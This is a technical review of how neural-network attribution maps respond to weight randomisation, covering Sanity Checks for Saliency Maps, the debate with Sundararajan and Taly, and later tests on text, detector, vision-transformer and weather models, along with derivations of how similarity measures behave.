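# Robustness of neural-network explanations to weight changes, and the persistence of learned features after weight randomisation

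## What an explanation is, and how it should respond to a change in the weights

An explanation of a neural network's output, or attribution map, is a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the explanation gives every pixel a score, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. People want these maps because the network itself is hard to read. It is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training.

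A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should depend on them. Researchers can easily test this by replacing some or all of the trained weights with random numbers, recomputing the map for the same image, and measuring how much it has changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed this parameter randomisation test and reported that some popular methods give almost the same map for a trained network as for a random one. Researchers still disagree about what that result proves. A map can appear unchanged because the method does not depend on the weights, because the similarity measure misses the change, or because a partly randomised network still retains much of what it learned.

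### The parts of a network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a matrix of weights, adds some learned constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every result. The last layer usually omits $\phi$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole as

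$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

where $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$. The usual choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The number that a unit puts out is its activation. In a classifier the last layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Below, $S_c(x)$ stands for the logit of class $c$.

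Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights (a filter) across the picture and produce one map of activations per filter. Many also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is the function its layers compute. Random weights in $g$ add noise to the signal, but the block still passes $x$ on to the next layer.

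Entry $i$ of the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x$ is the rate at which the logit $S_c$ changes with $x_i$. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the output back to the input. It multiplies the signal by each layer's weights and sets it to zero at every ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass.

### The explanation methods

Let $E(x;w)$ be the explanation of an input $x$ for a network with weights $w$ and a chosen class $c$. For an input with $d$ entries, the explanation normally has $d$ scores. The network alone does not determine these scores. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of scores fit, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to account for. Explanation methods differ in the other conditions they place on the scores.

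The simplest explanation method uses the gradient itself, $E_{\text{grad}}=\partial S_c/\partial x$. The sign of each score separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, but this distinction is lost if the user takes absolute values. A more serious weakness is that the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so it assigns no importance to the only input.

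Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the entry it belongs to:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}} = x\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two questions at stake here. The gradient is a local explanation, about what a tiny change to the input would do. The product is a global one, about how much each entry contributed compared with a zero in its place.

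Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$ (for images, often a black picture) to the input:

$$E_{\text{IG}} = (x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is $\tfrac12$, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, 2, gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, Integrated Gradients scores add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

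SmoothGrad tackles noise in the maps. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, explains each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$E_{\text{SG}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N E(x+\eta_k;w),\qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $E$ is usually the plain gradient.

Guided Backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. It changes the backward pass itself. Suppose a signal $R$ arrives from above at a ReLU whose forward input was $z$. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $z>0$. Guided Backpropagation passes it on only if $z>0$ and $R>0$, and otherwise sends zero. The result is no longer the gradient of the network's function, and evidence against a class can disappear from it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the small network

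$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,-1)$, so raising $x_2$ lowers the output. Guided Backpropagation returns $(1,0)$ because it zeroes the negative signal that reaches the ReLU of $x_2$. It gives $x_2$ a score of zero at every input.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method of the same name that works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let $A^k$ be the activation map of filter $k$ in that layer, with $Z$ positions. The method averages the gradient over the map to get the filter's importance, then adds up the maps with these importances as factors and keeps the positive part:

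$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{GC}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. The weights below that layer affect the map only through the activations $A^k$, and the weights above it only through the factors $\alpha_k$. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the map from Guided Backpropagation.

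Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then shares those amounts out again, down to the input. If $z_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ times the activation of unit $i$, the version known as the $\epsilon$-rule gives unit $i$ the relevance

$$r_i^{(l)}=\sum_j\frac{z_{ji}}{s_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,r_j^{(l+1)},\qquad s_j=\sum_{i'}z_{ji'}+b_j$$

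The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), it also absorbs some relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other.

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's $\epsilon$-rule returns exactly gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, provided $\epsilon$ is small enough to neglect. This is because the $\epsilon$-rule multiplies by $\phi(z)/z$ at each nonlinearity where backpropagation multiplies by the slope $\phi'(z)$, and for ReLU both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Any finding about gradient times input in such networks therefore also applies to the $\epsilon$-rule. The proof does not extend to LRP's other rules.

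### A linear model with numbers

Take $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Ancona and colleagues use a model of this kind to predict the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, with $w=(1.05,\,10)$ and $x=(100{,}000,\;1{,}000)$. The gradient is $(1.05,\,10)$, that is, the weights themselves, and it favours the second investment. Gradient times input is $(105{,}000,\;10{,}000)$ and favours the first, which did supply most of the total of 115,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second score, a slip of arithmetic.)

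If we replace the weights with random ones, say $(-0.7,\,0.4)$, the gradient becomes $(-0.7,\,0.4)$ and retains nothing of the old weights. Gradient times input becomes $(-70{,}000,\;400)$. Its first score is still much larger in size than its second, but now only because $x_1$ is a hundred times $x_2$. If both random weights come from the same normal distribution around zero, the second score is larger in size only when $|w_2|>100\,|w_1|$, which happens about six times in a thousand. The first score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

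This also happens with images. A pixel with value zero gets a score of zero under any weights, and bright pixels tend to get large scores, so the outline of the object remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues describe the result for a random linear model as a noisy version of the input image, whereas the plain gradient gives white noise.

In the linear case, SmoothGrad returns $w$, since the slope is the same at every noisy copy. Integrated Gradients returns $(x-\bar x)\odot w$, since the slope is constant along the line. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly give $(x-\bar x)\odot w/2$, because their integral contains an extra factor of $\alpha$. The halved scores violate completeness, since with a zero baseline they would add up to 57,500 instead of 115,000. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients and the $\epsilon$-rule both give the same result as gradient times input. Guided Backpropagation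 and Grad-CAM do not apply, as the model has neither a ReLU nor a convolutional layer.

### Explanation distortion and the two demands on it

To compare methods, researchers need a number for how far the explanations move when the weights go from $w$ to $w'$. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how the literature formalises such properties, write the quantity for one input as a distance between two explanations. Averaged over $n$ test inputs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, it becomes the explanation distortion:

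$$D(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n d\big(E(x^{(k)};w),\,E(x^{(k)};w')\big)$$

The input and the class $c$ stay fixed, and only the weights differ. The distance $d$ can be, for example, the mean squared difference between scores, or one minus a similarity such as the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. The choice of distance has large effects. In the investment example, the two gradient-times-input maps have the same ranking by absolute score but opposite rankings by signed score.

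Whether a large distortion is good or bad depends on how the change in weights affected the function the network computes. This leads to two requirements.

| | The explanation changes | The explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The function changes** | As it should be | Failure: the explanation is insensitive to what the network computes |
| **The function stays the same** | Failure: the explanation depends on how the network is built, not on what it computes | As it should be |

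A method that fails in the top right cell cannot help anyone find a fault in a network, since the map would look the same without the fault. Randomisation tests look for this failure, but an explanation can correctly stay the same when the network changes. Adding 5 to the final bias changes every output but no slope, so the gradient should stay the same. Two networks can also differ only at inputs far from the one under study. Such coincidences are unlikely across a whole test set when the new weights are random, so a distortion near zero remains suspicious. Much of the later dispute is about how large the distortion should be, which the tests' basic requirement leaves open.

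The bottom row requires exactly zero distortion, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, and that this idea does not involve how the network computes the output. Training may also reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, simply because of where it started. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all meet the requirement automatically, because the function alone determines its slopes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad to the list. Someone who wants to know how a network reaches its output, and not only what the output depends on, could reasonably reject the requirement.

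LRP is a harder case than the literature suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the small network $f$ above with

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

which has the same output for every input, and they report that LRP explains the two differently. Yet the $\epsilon$-rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, and gradient times input cannot tell $f$ from $g$. The conflict goes away once one looks at the bias. At $x=(3,1)$ the rule as written above, with $b_j$ in the denominator, gives $(3,-1)$ for both networks. If one leaves the bias out, so that the inputs have to share the whole output between them, the scores are $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,-1)$ for $g$. Whether LRP breaks implementation invariance thus depends on which LRP a researcher runs.

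### Kinds of weight change

Full randomisation replaces every weight with a fresh random value. The architecture is unchanged, and so is the architectural prior, which gives even an untrained convolutional network structured responses to images. Cascading randomisation randomises layers one after another, usually from the output layer down, without restoring those already randomised. Independent randomisation randomises one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates how much an explanation depends on that layer. Both of these partial schemes leave some layers trained, so the network may hold retained features, which are responses from training that are still measurable.

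Adding small random noise $\eta$ to the weights, so that $w'=w+\eta$, is a different kind of test. The function changes slightly, and a reasonable user expects the explanation to change slightly too. Here a large change in the explanation counts against the method, or against the network if its slopes are themselves erratic.

Retraining changes all the weights at once but keeps the task the same. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) studies a minimal version, in which two training sets differ in a single example, and derives a bound on how far apart the resulting maps can be. The word "robust" can cause confusion when discussing retraining. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation robust if it stays similar when a new model with similar predictive performance replaces the old one.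 Subhash and colleagues want the distance between explanations to be large when the weights are randomised. Both requirements are sensible because they concern different changes, but models with similar performance don't necessarily compute the same function. Two networks can each be right on 90 per cent of images while relying on different parts of them, in which case their explanations ought to differ.

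A function-preserving change to the weights leaves the network's output the same for every input. A simple example is to double the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halve the weights that lead out of it. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the two changes cancel.

"Every input" is a strict condition. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which an adversary builds a model that behaves exactly like the original but has manipulated explanations. For a gradient explanation, this is possible only if the two functions differ on some inputs, such as images unlike any in the data, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients everywhere.

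## Randomisation experiments on image classifiers and beyond

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported the first experiments in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used three trained networks, which were Inception v3, a large convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and two small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tested 200 images from each dataset, taking the ImageNet images from ten very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving. They ran both cascading and independent randomisation. They measured similarity only with the Spearman correlation, because they thought explanations are mainly used to rank the parts of the input.

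The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first and then held steady through the middle layers. The researchers drew the sweeping conclusion that random networks give explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones.

They also offered a conjecture about the cause. Write the network as $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, where $g$ is the lower layers with weights $\gamma$ and $f$ is the upper layers with weights $\theta$. The conjecture is that

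$$E(x)\propto h\big(g(x;\gamma)\big)$$

where $h$ stands for whatever the explanation method does. The upper weights $\theta$ have dropped out. This would explain why a map survives the randomisation of the upper layers, but not why it survives once the cascade reaches the bottom and $\gamma$ is random too. For that they appealed to the architectural prior. They cited a result by Alain and Bengio, who got a test error of only 2 per cent on MNIST from the features of an untrained convolutional network.

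*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper later that year, partly in response to a critical note by Sundararajan and Taly. It makes the narrower claim that only some methods fail and that the plain gradient passes.

### Seventeen steps through Inception v3

In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues ran cascading randomisation on Inception v3. The network consists of blocks that each hold filters of several sizes, so they randomised a whole block at a time, including its biases and the variables that normalise its activations. After 17 steps, no trained values remained. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They also ran the procedure on small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

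All of these networks were accurate before randomisation. Inception v3 had the correct label among its top five predictions for 93.9 per cent of test images, and the two MNIST networks classified 99.2 and 98.7 per cent of theirs correctly.

They compared the maps in four ways:

- the Spearman correlation of the signed scores;
- the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores;
- SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch;
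- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map.

They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, since both suit natural images better than digits on a black background. To see how unrelated maps score, they compared explanations of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero. Comparing two noise images also gave scores near zero, with a maximum of 0.078 for HOG. This baseline is lenient because two maps of the same photograph can share an outline for reasons unrelated to the weights, while noise has no such outline.

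Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed again. Their maps stayed the same after randomisation on every network and dataset, for reasons that other researchers have since worked out mathematically. An appendix gives a medical example, an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map is virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

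The explanations from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, and both methods pass the paper's test. However, Grad-CAM does not pass on every measure. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 is at the top of the chart with those of the two methods that fail.

The similarity metrics disagreed about Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. In the maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird is still visible after several blocks have been randomised, and the absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflect this. The signed Spearman correlation, however, falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. On Inception v3, the signed curves of these two methods coincide with that of the plain gradient, so all three methods would pass the randomisation test if judged by signed rank correlation alone.

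"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input. The paper multiplies a fixed image, pixel by pixel, by two independent random vectors, which stand in for two unrelated gradients. The structure of the image dominates both products, especially when much of the image is black. For example, if 80 per cent of the pixels are black and the rest are equally bright, the absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the black pixels tie for last place in both products. The signed scores have a correlation of about zero, because a bright pixel is as likely to rank below the black ones as above them.

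Independent randomisation gave similar results. Randomising any single layer barely changed the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and the maps of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still resembled the input image.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The data randomisation test in the same paper changes what the network learns instead of erasing it. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two", and trained a network until it predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network had to memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

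The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, many scores switched sign, but the shape of the digit remained. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, and someone who saw only these maps could mistake them for sensible explanations.

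This test supports a different inference from the parameter test because both networks have learned something and fit their own training data. If a method's map stays the same, the method does not reflect the relation between images and labels, although it may still depend on the weights in other ways. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A map that looks the same after training on these cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

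A changed map is weaker evidence, because training twice on the correct labels from different random starting points also gives two sets of weights and possibly two different maps. One would need to make that comparison before attributing the change to the labels. Some similarity between maps is also legitimate. The background of an MNIST digit is black in every image, so a network that memorises labels still gets its information from the strokes, and a correct explanation would highlight them.

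### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with explanations for Inception v3 and found some of them strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that hardly respond to randomisation, were the closest matches by SSIM.

They also showed how edges can get into a map, using a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one $3\times3$ filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU and adds everything up:

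$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1}a_{i+p,\,j+q}\,w_{pq}$$

The gradient at a pixel thus depends on the image only through nine neighbouring units, each on or off, so it can take at most $2^9=512$ values. In an even region the nine units form the same pattern everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Along an edge the pattern differs from its surroundings, which makes the edge visible. This happens with random weights too. The authors suggest only tentatively that something similar holds in deeper networks.

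The comparison is a good argument against judging maps by eye. An edge map often coincides with the object in the picture, so a viewer who expects to see the object will find the explanation convincing. But a method can produce maps that resemble edges and still depend on the weights. In the one-layer network, the plain gradient also highlights edges, but its values change with $w$, and it passes the randomisation test on Inception v3. A trained network may also rely on edges, in which case a correct explanation should show them.

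### Text classifiers and object detectors

If multiplying by the input preserves the outline, leaving out that step should remove it. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this on an Inception network by comparing Integrated Gradients with a version that omits the factor $(x-\bar x)$ and keeps only the average gradient. During cascading randomisation, with ten random draws per layer, maps made without the factor looked random from the third layer on, while those made with it did not. Omitting the factor also roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. They saw the same on MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, where only the maps made with the factor kept the shape of the input.

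They then ran the cascade on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, and the median cosine similarity with the original explanation was close to zero. They attribute this to the way BERT represents each word, as a long vector of numbers. Integrated Gradients scores each number, and the researchers add up the scores to get one per word, so positive and negative scores largely cancel. The vectors also have no visible outline to preserve.

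Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but they used different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they applied the Spearman correlation to both, the median was close to zero for each. At least part of the difference between text and images therefore comes from the choice of measure.

They also measured infidelity, the gap between the output changes that an explanation predicts and those that occur. For the full Integrated Gradients, randomisation raised it from 2.8 on the trained Inception network to about 12.7 million partway down the cascade, but on BERT it stayed negligible. They think random weights make Inception's output a much rougher function, so a sum over a limited number of points no longer approximates the integral well. If so, some of the change in the image maps comes from numerical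 error.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, showed a different pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They combined each detector with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both, and randomised the weights a quarter at a time, using 15 images. They then scored the maps from the fully random detectors on six visual criteria, such as whether the map still traced edges or singled out the object, with a best possible score of 7.

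All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. The authors conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. (Yona and Greenfeld had already argued that it depends on the task.)

EfficientDet-D0's architecture weakens this conclusion. The model contains no ReLU, and Guided Backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs. The method that passed the test as Guided Backpropagation was therefore the plain gradient, so the result doesn't support Guided Backpropagation.

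The low scores on Faster R-CNN have a separate cause. With random weights, its maps show a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM rates the maps as fairly similar because of this grid, even when the grid's centre has moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained a detector for marine debris on random class labels and noisy box positions until it reached a precision of 80 per cent on its training data. None of the four methods failed this test. Guided Backpropagation did better than it had on digits, but the researchers judged the maps by eye, and some differed only in texture and intensity.

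### Vision transformers and medical images

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the test on vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and mix information between them through attention layers, which compute how much information each patch should take from each of the others.

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built a transformer-like classifier whose output is a sum of contributions from single patches, so each prediction comes with its explanation. Under cascading randomisation, the rank and Pearson correlations with the original map both dropped below 0.5 and then stayed level as more layers were randomised, which they regard as passing the test.

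*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports similar numbers but draws the opposite conclusion, counting them as a failure. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the paper tested a form of LRP that shares out positive and negative contributions separately. After full randomisation, its maps kept a Spearman correlation of 0.454 between absolute scores, the highest of the methods tested, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, LRP's $\epsilon$-rule kept 0.341 and 0.457. Researchers have no agreed threshold, so a correlation a little under 0.5 can support either verdict.

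The same paper then describes the backward pass as a set of random paths from the output to the input, and measures how much the probabilities of these paths differ between two networks. The measure, the Hellinger distance, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. The distance rose sharply at the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for a fully random network. Across images, its correlation with the similarity of the maps was very weak (at most 0.19 in absolute value). The computation behind a map can evidently change while the map keeps its structure. But because the distance levels off so early, it is a poor measure of how much each further layer matters.

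*qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer with a built-in explanation and tests it on medical images. Its results show that different measures can give very different pictures of how much a map has changed. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

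The cosine similarity is high because the map is smooth and has no negative scores. For two unrelated maps with mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is roughly $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, this is 0.96. Integrated Gradients changed the most of the methods compared, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 in the same test.

Other recent papers use the test more casually. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) randomised ViT-B/16 in a cascade and noted that maps from the Grad-ECLIP method changed visibly, although *Sanity Checks* had warned against judging such changes by eye. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) illustrates the test with one picture of a sea lion on VGG16. The animal's shape disappears from the map first, and the fine edges only later, when the cascade reaches the lower layers. This fits the workshop paper's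 conjecture that an explanation can draw mostly on the lower layers, which stay trained until late in a cascade.

Pretraining may also affect how much explanations depend on a network's learned weights. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 convolutional networks and vision transformers on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. They report that explanations depended more on the learned weights in networks pretrained on another large dataset, but were not consistently closer to the regions that human annotators had marked.

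### A weather model with controls

Most of these studies do not adequately establish how similar two explanations would be if they shared the input and the architecture but nothing learned. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *GNN-VIEW*. Their model forecasts the weather six hours ahead on a graph of points that covers the globe. Its input is 166 fields, such as temperature at a given height, totalling about 4.8 million numbers. An explanation assigns each of these numbers a score for one forecast value at one place.

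They randomised all the weights at once, with five different random seeds, and made four comparisons:

| Explanation of | Compared with | What the similarity measures |
|---|---|---|
| the trained model | a random model | how much of the explanation survives without training |
| a random model | another random model | how much agreement comes from the input and the architecture alone |
| the trained model | the input itself | how far the explanation copies the input |
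| a random model | the input itself | the same, without any learning |

They used the Pearson correlation for the scores because most are close to zero and would inflate a Spearman correlation. They also ranked the input fields by their share of the total absolute score and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which counts how many pairs of fields are in the same order. They did this for a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, for 50 forecast values picked at random, and for 50 with the largest errors.

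For the hurricane, the trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random models' explanations than those were to one another, so training changed the explanations more than a change of random seed does. The two larger sets of forecasts showed the same result, and gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients. The scores had almost no spatial resemblance to the input, although fields with large values tended to receive a large share.

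Lucatelli and colleagues contrast this with the poor results for Integrated Gradients in *Sanity Checks*. The contrast is partly due to the measure, because their Pearson correlation keeps the signs, and the signed ranking on Inception v3 had also collapsed. However, the result also held for the ranking of fields, which uses absolute scores. A forecast also depends mostly on nearby weather, so the explanation is concentrated there and cannot trace the outline of the whole input as a saliency map of a photograph can.

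*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls both the parameter test and the label test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless. Lucatelli and colleagues therefore added a deletion test, in which they removed input fields by replacing them with their average values. The forecast changed more when they started with the fields that the explanation ranked highest than when they removed fields in random order. When they removed one field at a time, the explanation's scores also predicted the change in the forecast better than the size of the field's values did.

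## How the similarity measure affects the result

*Sanity Checks* compared the same Integrated Gradients maps using two measures. The absolute Spearman correlation suggested that the method hardly responds to randomised weights, while the signed correlation suggested that it responds at once. Interpreting either result requires knowing what score the measure gives to two maps that have nothing learned in common, which for some measures is almost 1 rather than 0.

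### Black pixels in the ranking

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised this problem in *A Note About*, a reply to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They discussed only Integrated Gradients and only MNIST. They argued that the workshop paper had not shown explanations to be untrustworthy, but they did not claim that explanations are trustworthy.

Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and the baseline $\bar x$ is also black. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x-\bar x$, so it gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. The workshop paper ranked the scores by absolute value, which put these zeros at the bottom of every map. As a result, nearly four fifths of the pixels in a typical image rank lowest for any two networks, whether or not their weights are similar.

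A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a share $p$ of the scores is zero in both maps, and that the remaining scores are positive and independent of each other. Divide the ranks by the number of pixels, so that they run from 0 to 1 with an average of $\tfrac12$. The zeros tie, and each gets the rank $p/2$. The other ranks spread evenly between $p$ and 1, with an average of $(1+p)/2$. The zeros therefore lie $(1-p)/2$ below the overall average, and the other scores lie $p/2$ above it on average. In both maps these are the same pixels, so the covariance of the ranks is

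$$p\Big(\frac{1-p}{2}\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(\frac p2\Big)^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{4}$$

The spread among the non-zero scores adds nothing to the covariance, because they are independent, but it adds $(1-p)^3/12$ to the variance of the ranks in each map. The Spearman correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

$$\rho=\frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4+(1-p)^3/12}=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

The formula gives 0.27 for $p=0.1$, 0.86 for $p=0.5$ and 0.98 for $p=0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the effect by simulation, using random vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The correlation between the vectors was above 0.8 when half of their entries were shared zeros. The formula also accounts for the correlations of nearly 1 in the workshop paper.

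Keeping the signs removes the effect if positive and negative scores are equally common. The zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking, where their average rank equals that of the other pixels, so the covariance is zero. But if a share $q$ of the non-zero scores in each map is positive, the correlation between unrelated maps is the value above times $(2q-1)^2$. With $p=0.8$ and $q=0.75$, the correlation is still 0.25. For Grad-CAM, the signed and absolute correlations are identical because its final ReLU removes all negative scores.

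### The plateau at 0.4

Sundararajan and Taly proposed ranking only the pixels that differ from the baseline, which on MNIST means those that are not black. They repeated the cascading randomisation on a small convolutional network and averaged over 50 images. The resulting rank correlation dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer, then stayed near 0.4 as they continued down to the first convolutional layer.

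One explanation for the plateau is the multiplication with the input, which gives bright pixels more weight in both maps. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, so the map is the image times a random vector. To test this explanation, images were multiplied by two independent random vectors, and the absolute values of the products were correlated. The average correlation was 0.424 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), roughly the level of the plateau. It fell to 0 when the signs were kept and all the pixels were used.

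This check is the most useful part of the reply because it gives the similarity score for two maps that share only the input. The value 0.424 applies only to MNIST with a black baseline and would have to be recalculated for other images. It would be zero if all the strokes were equally bright. The match is consistent with nothing learned surviving in the map, but it is not precise enough to rule out a small surviving part.

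### What people see in the maps

In the later version of their work, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and absolute correlations. They also printed the maps both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. They agreed that randomisation disrupts the signs of Integrated Gradients. Their criticism was now about how viewers see the maps, and they described a "visual perception versus ranking dichotomy" in which the signed ranking changes but the picture still looks the same.

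Sundararajan and Taly also blamed the workshop paper's pictures, because they were drawn from absolute values. Their own pictures show positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, and parts of a handwritten 8 change sign as the weights become random. The trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while the maps made after randomisation look disjointed. Below each map they print the sum of its scores, which approaches zero during randomisation. By completeness, this sum equals the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for a black picture. A heatmap cannot show the sum, because the software stretches every map to the full range of brightness.

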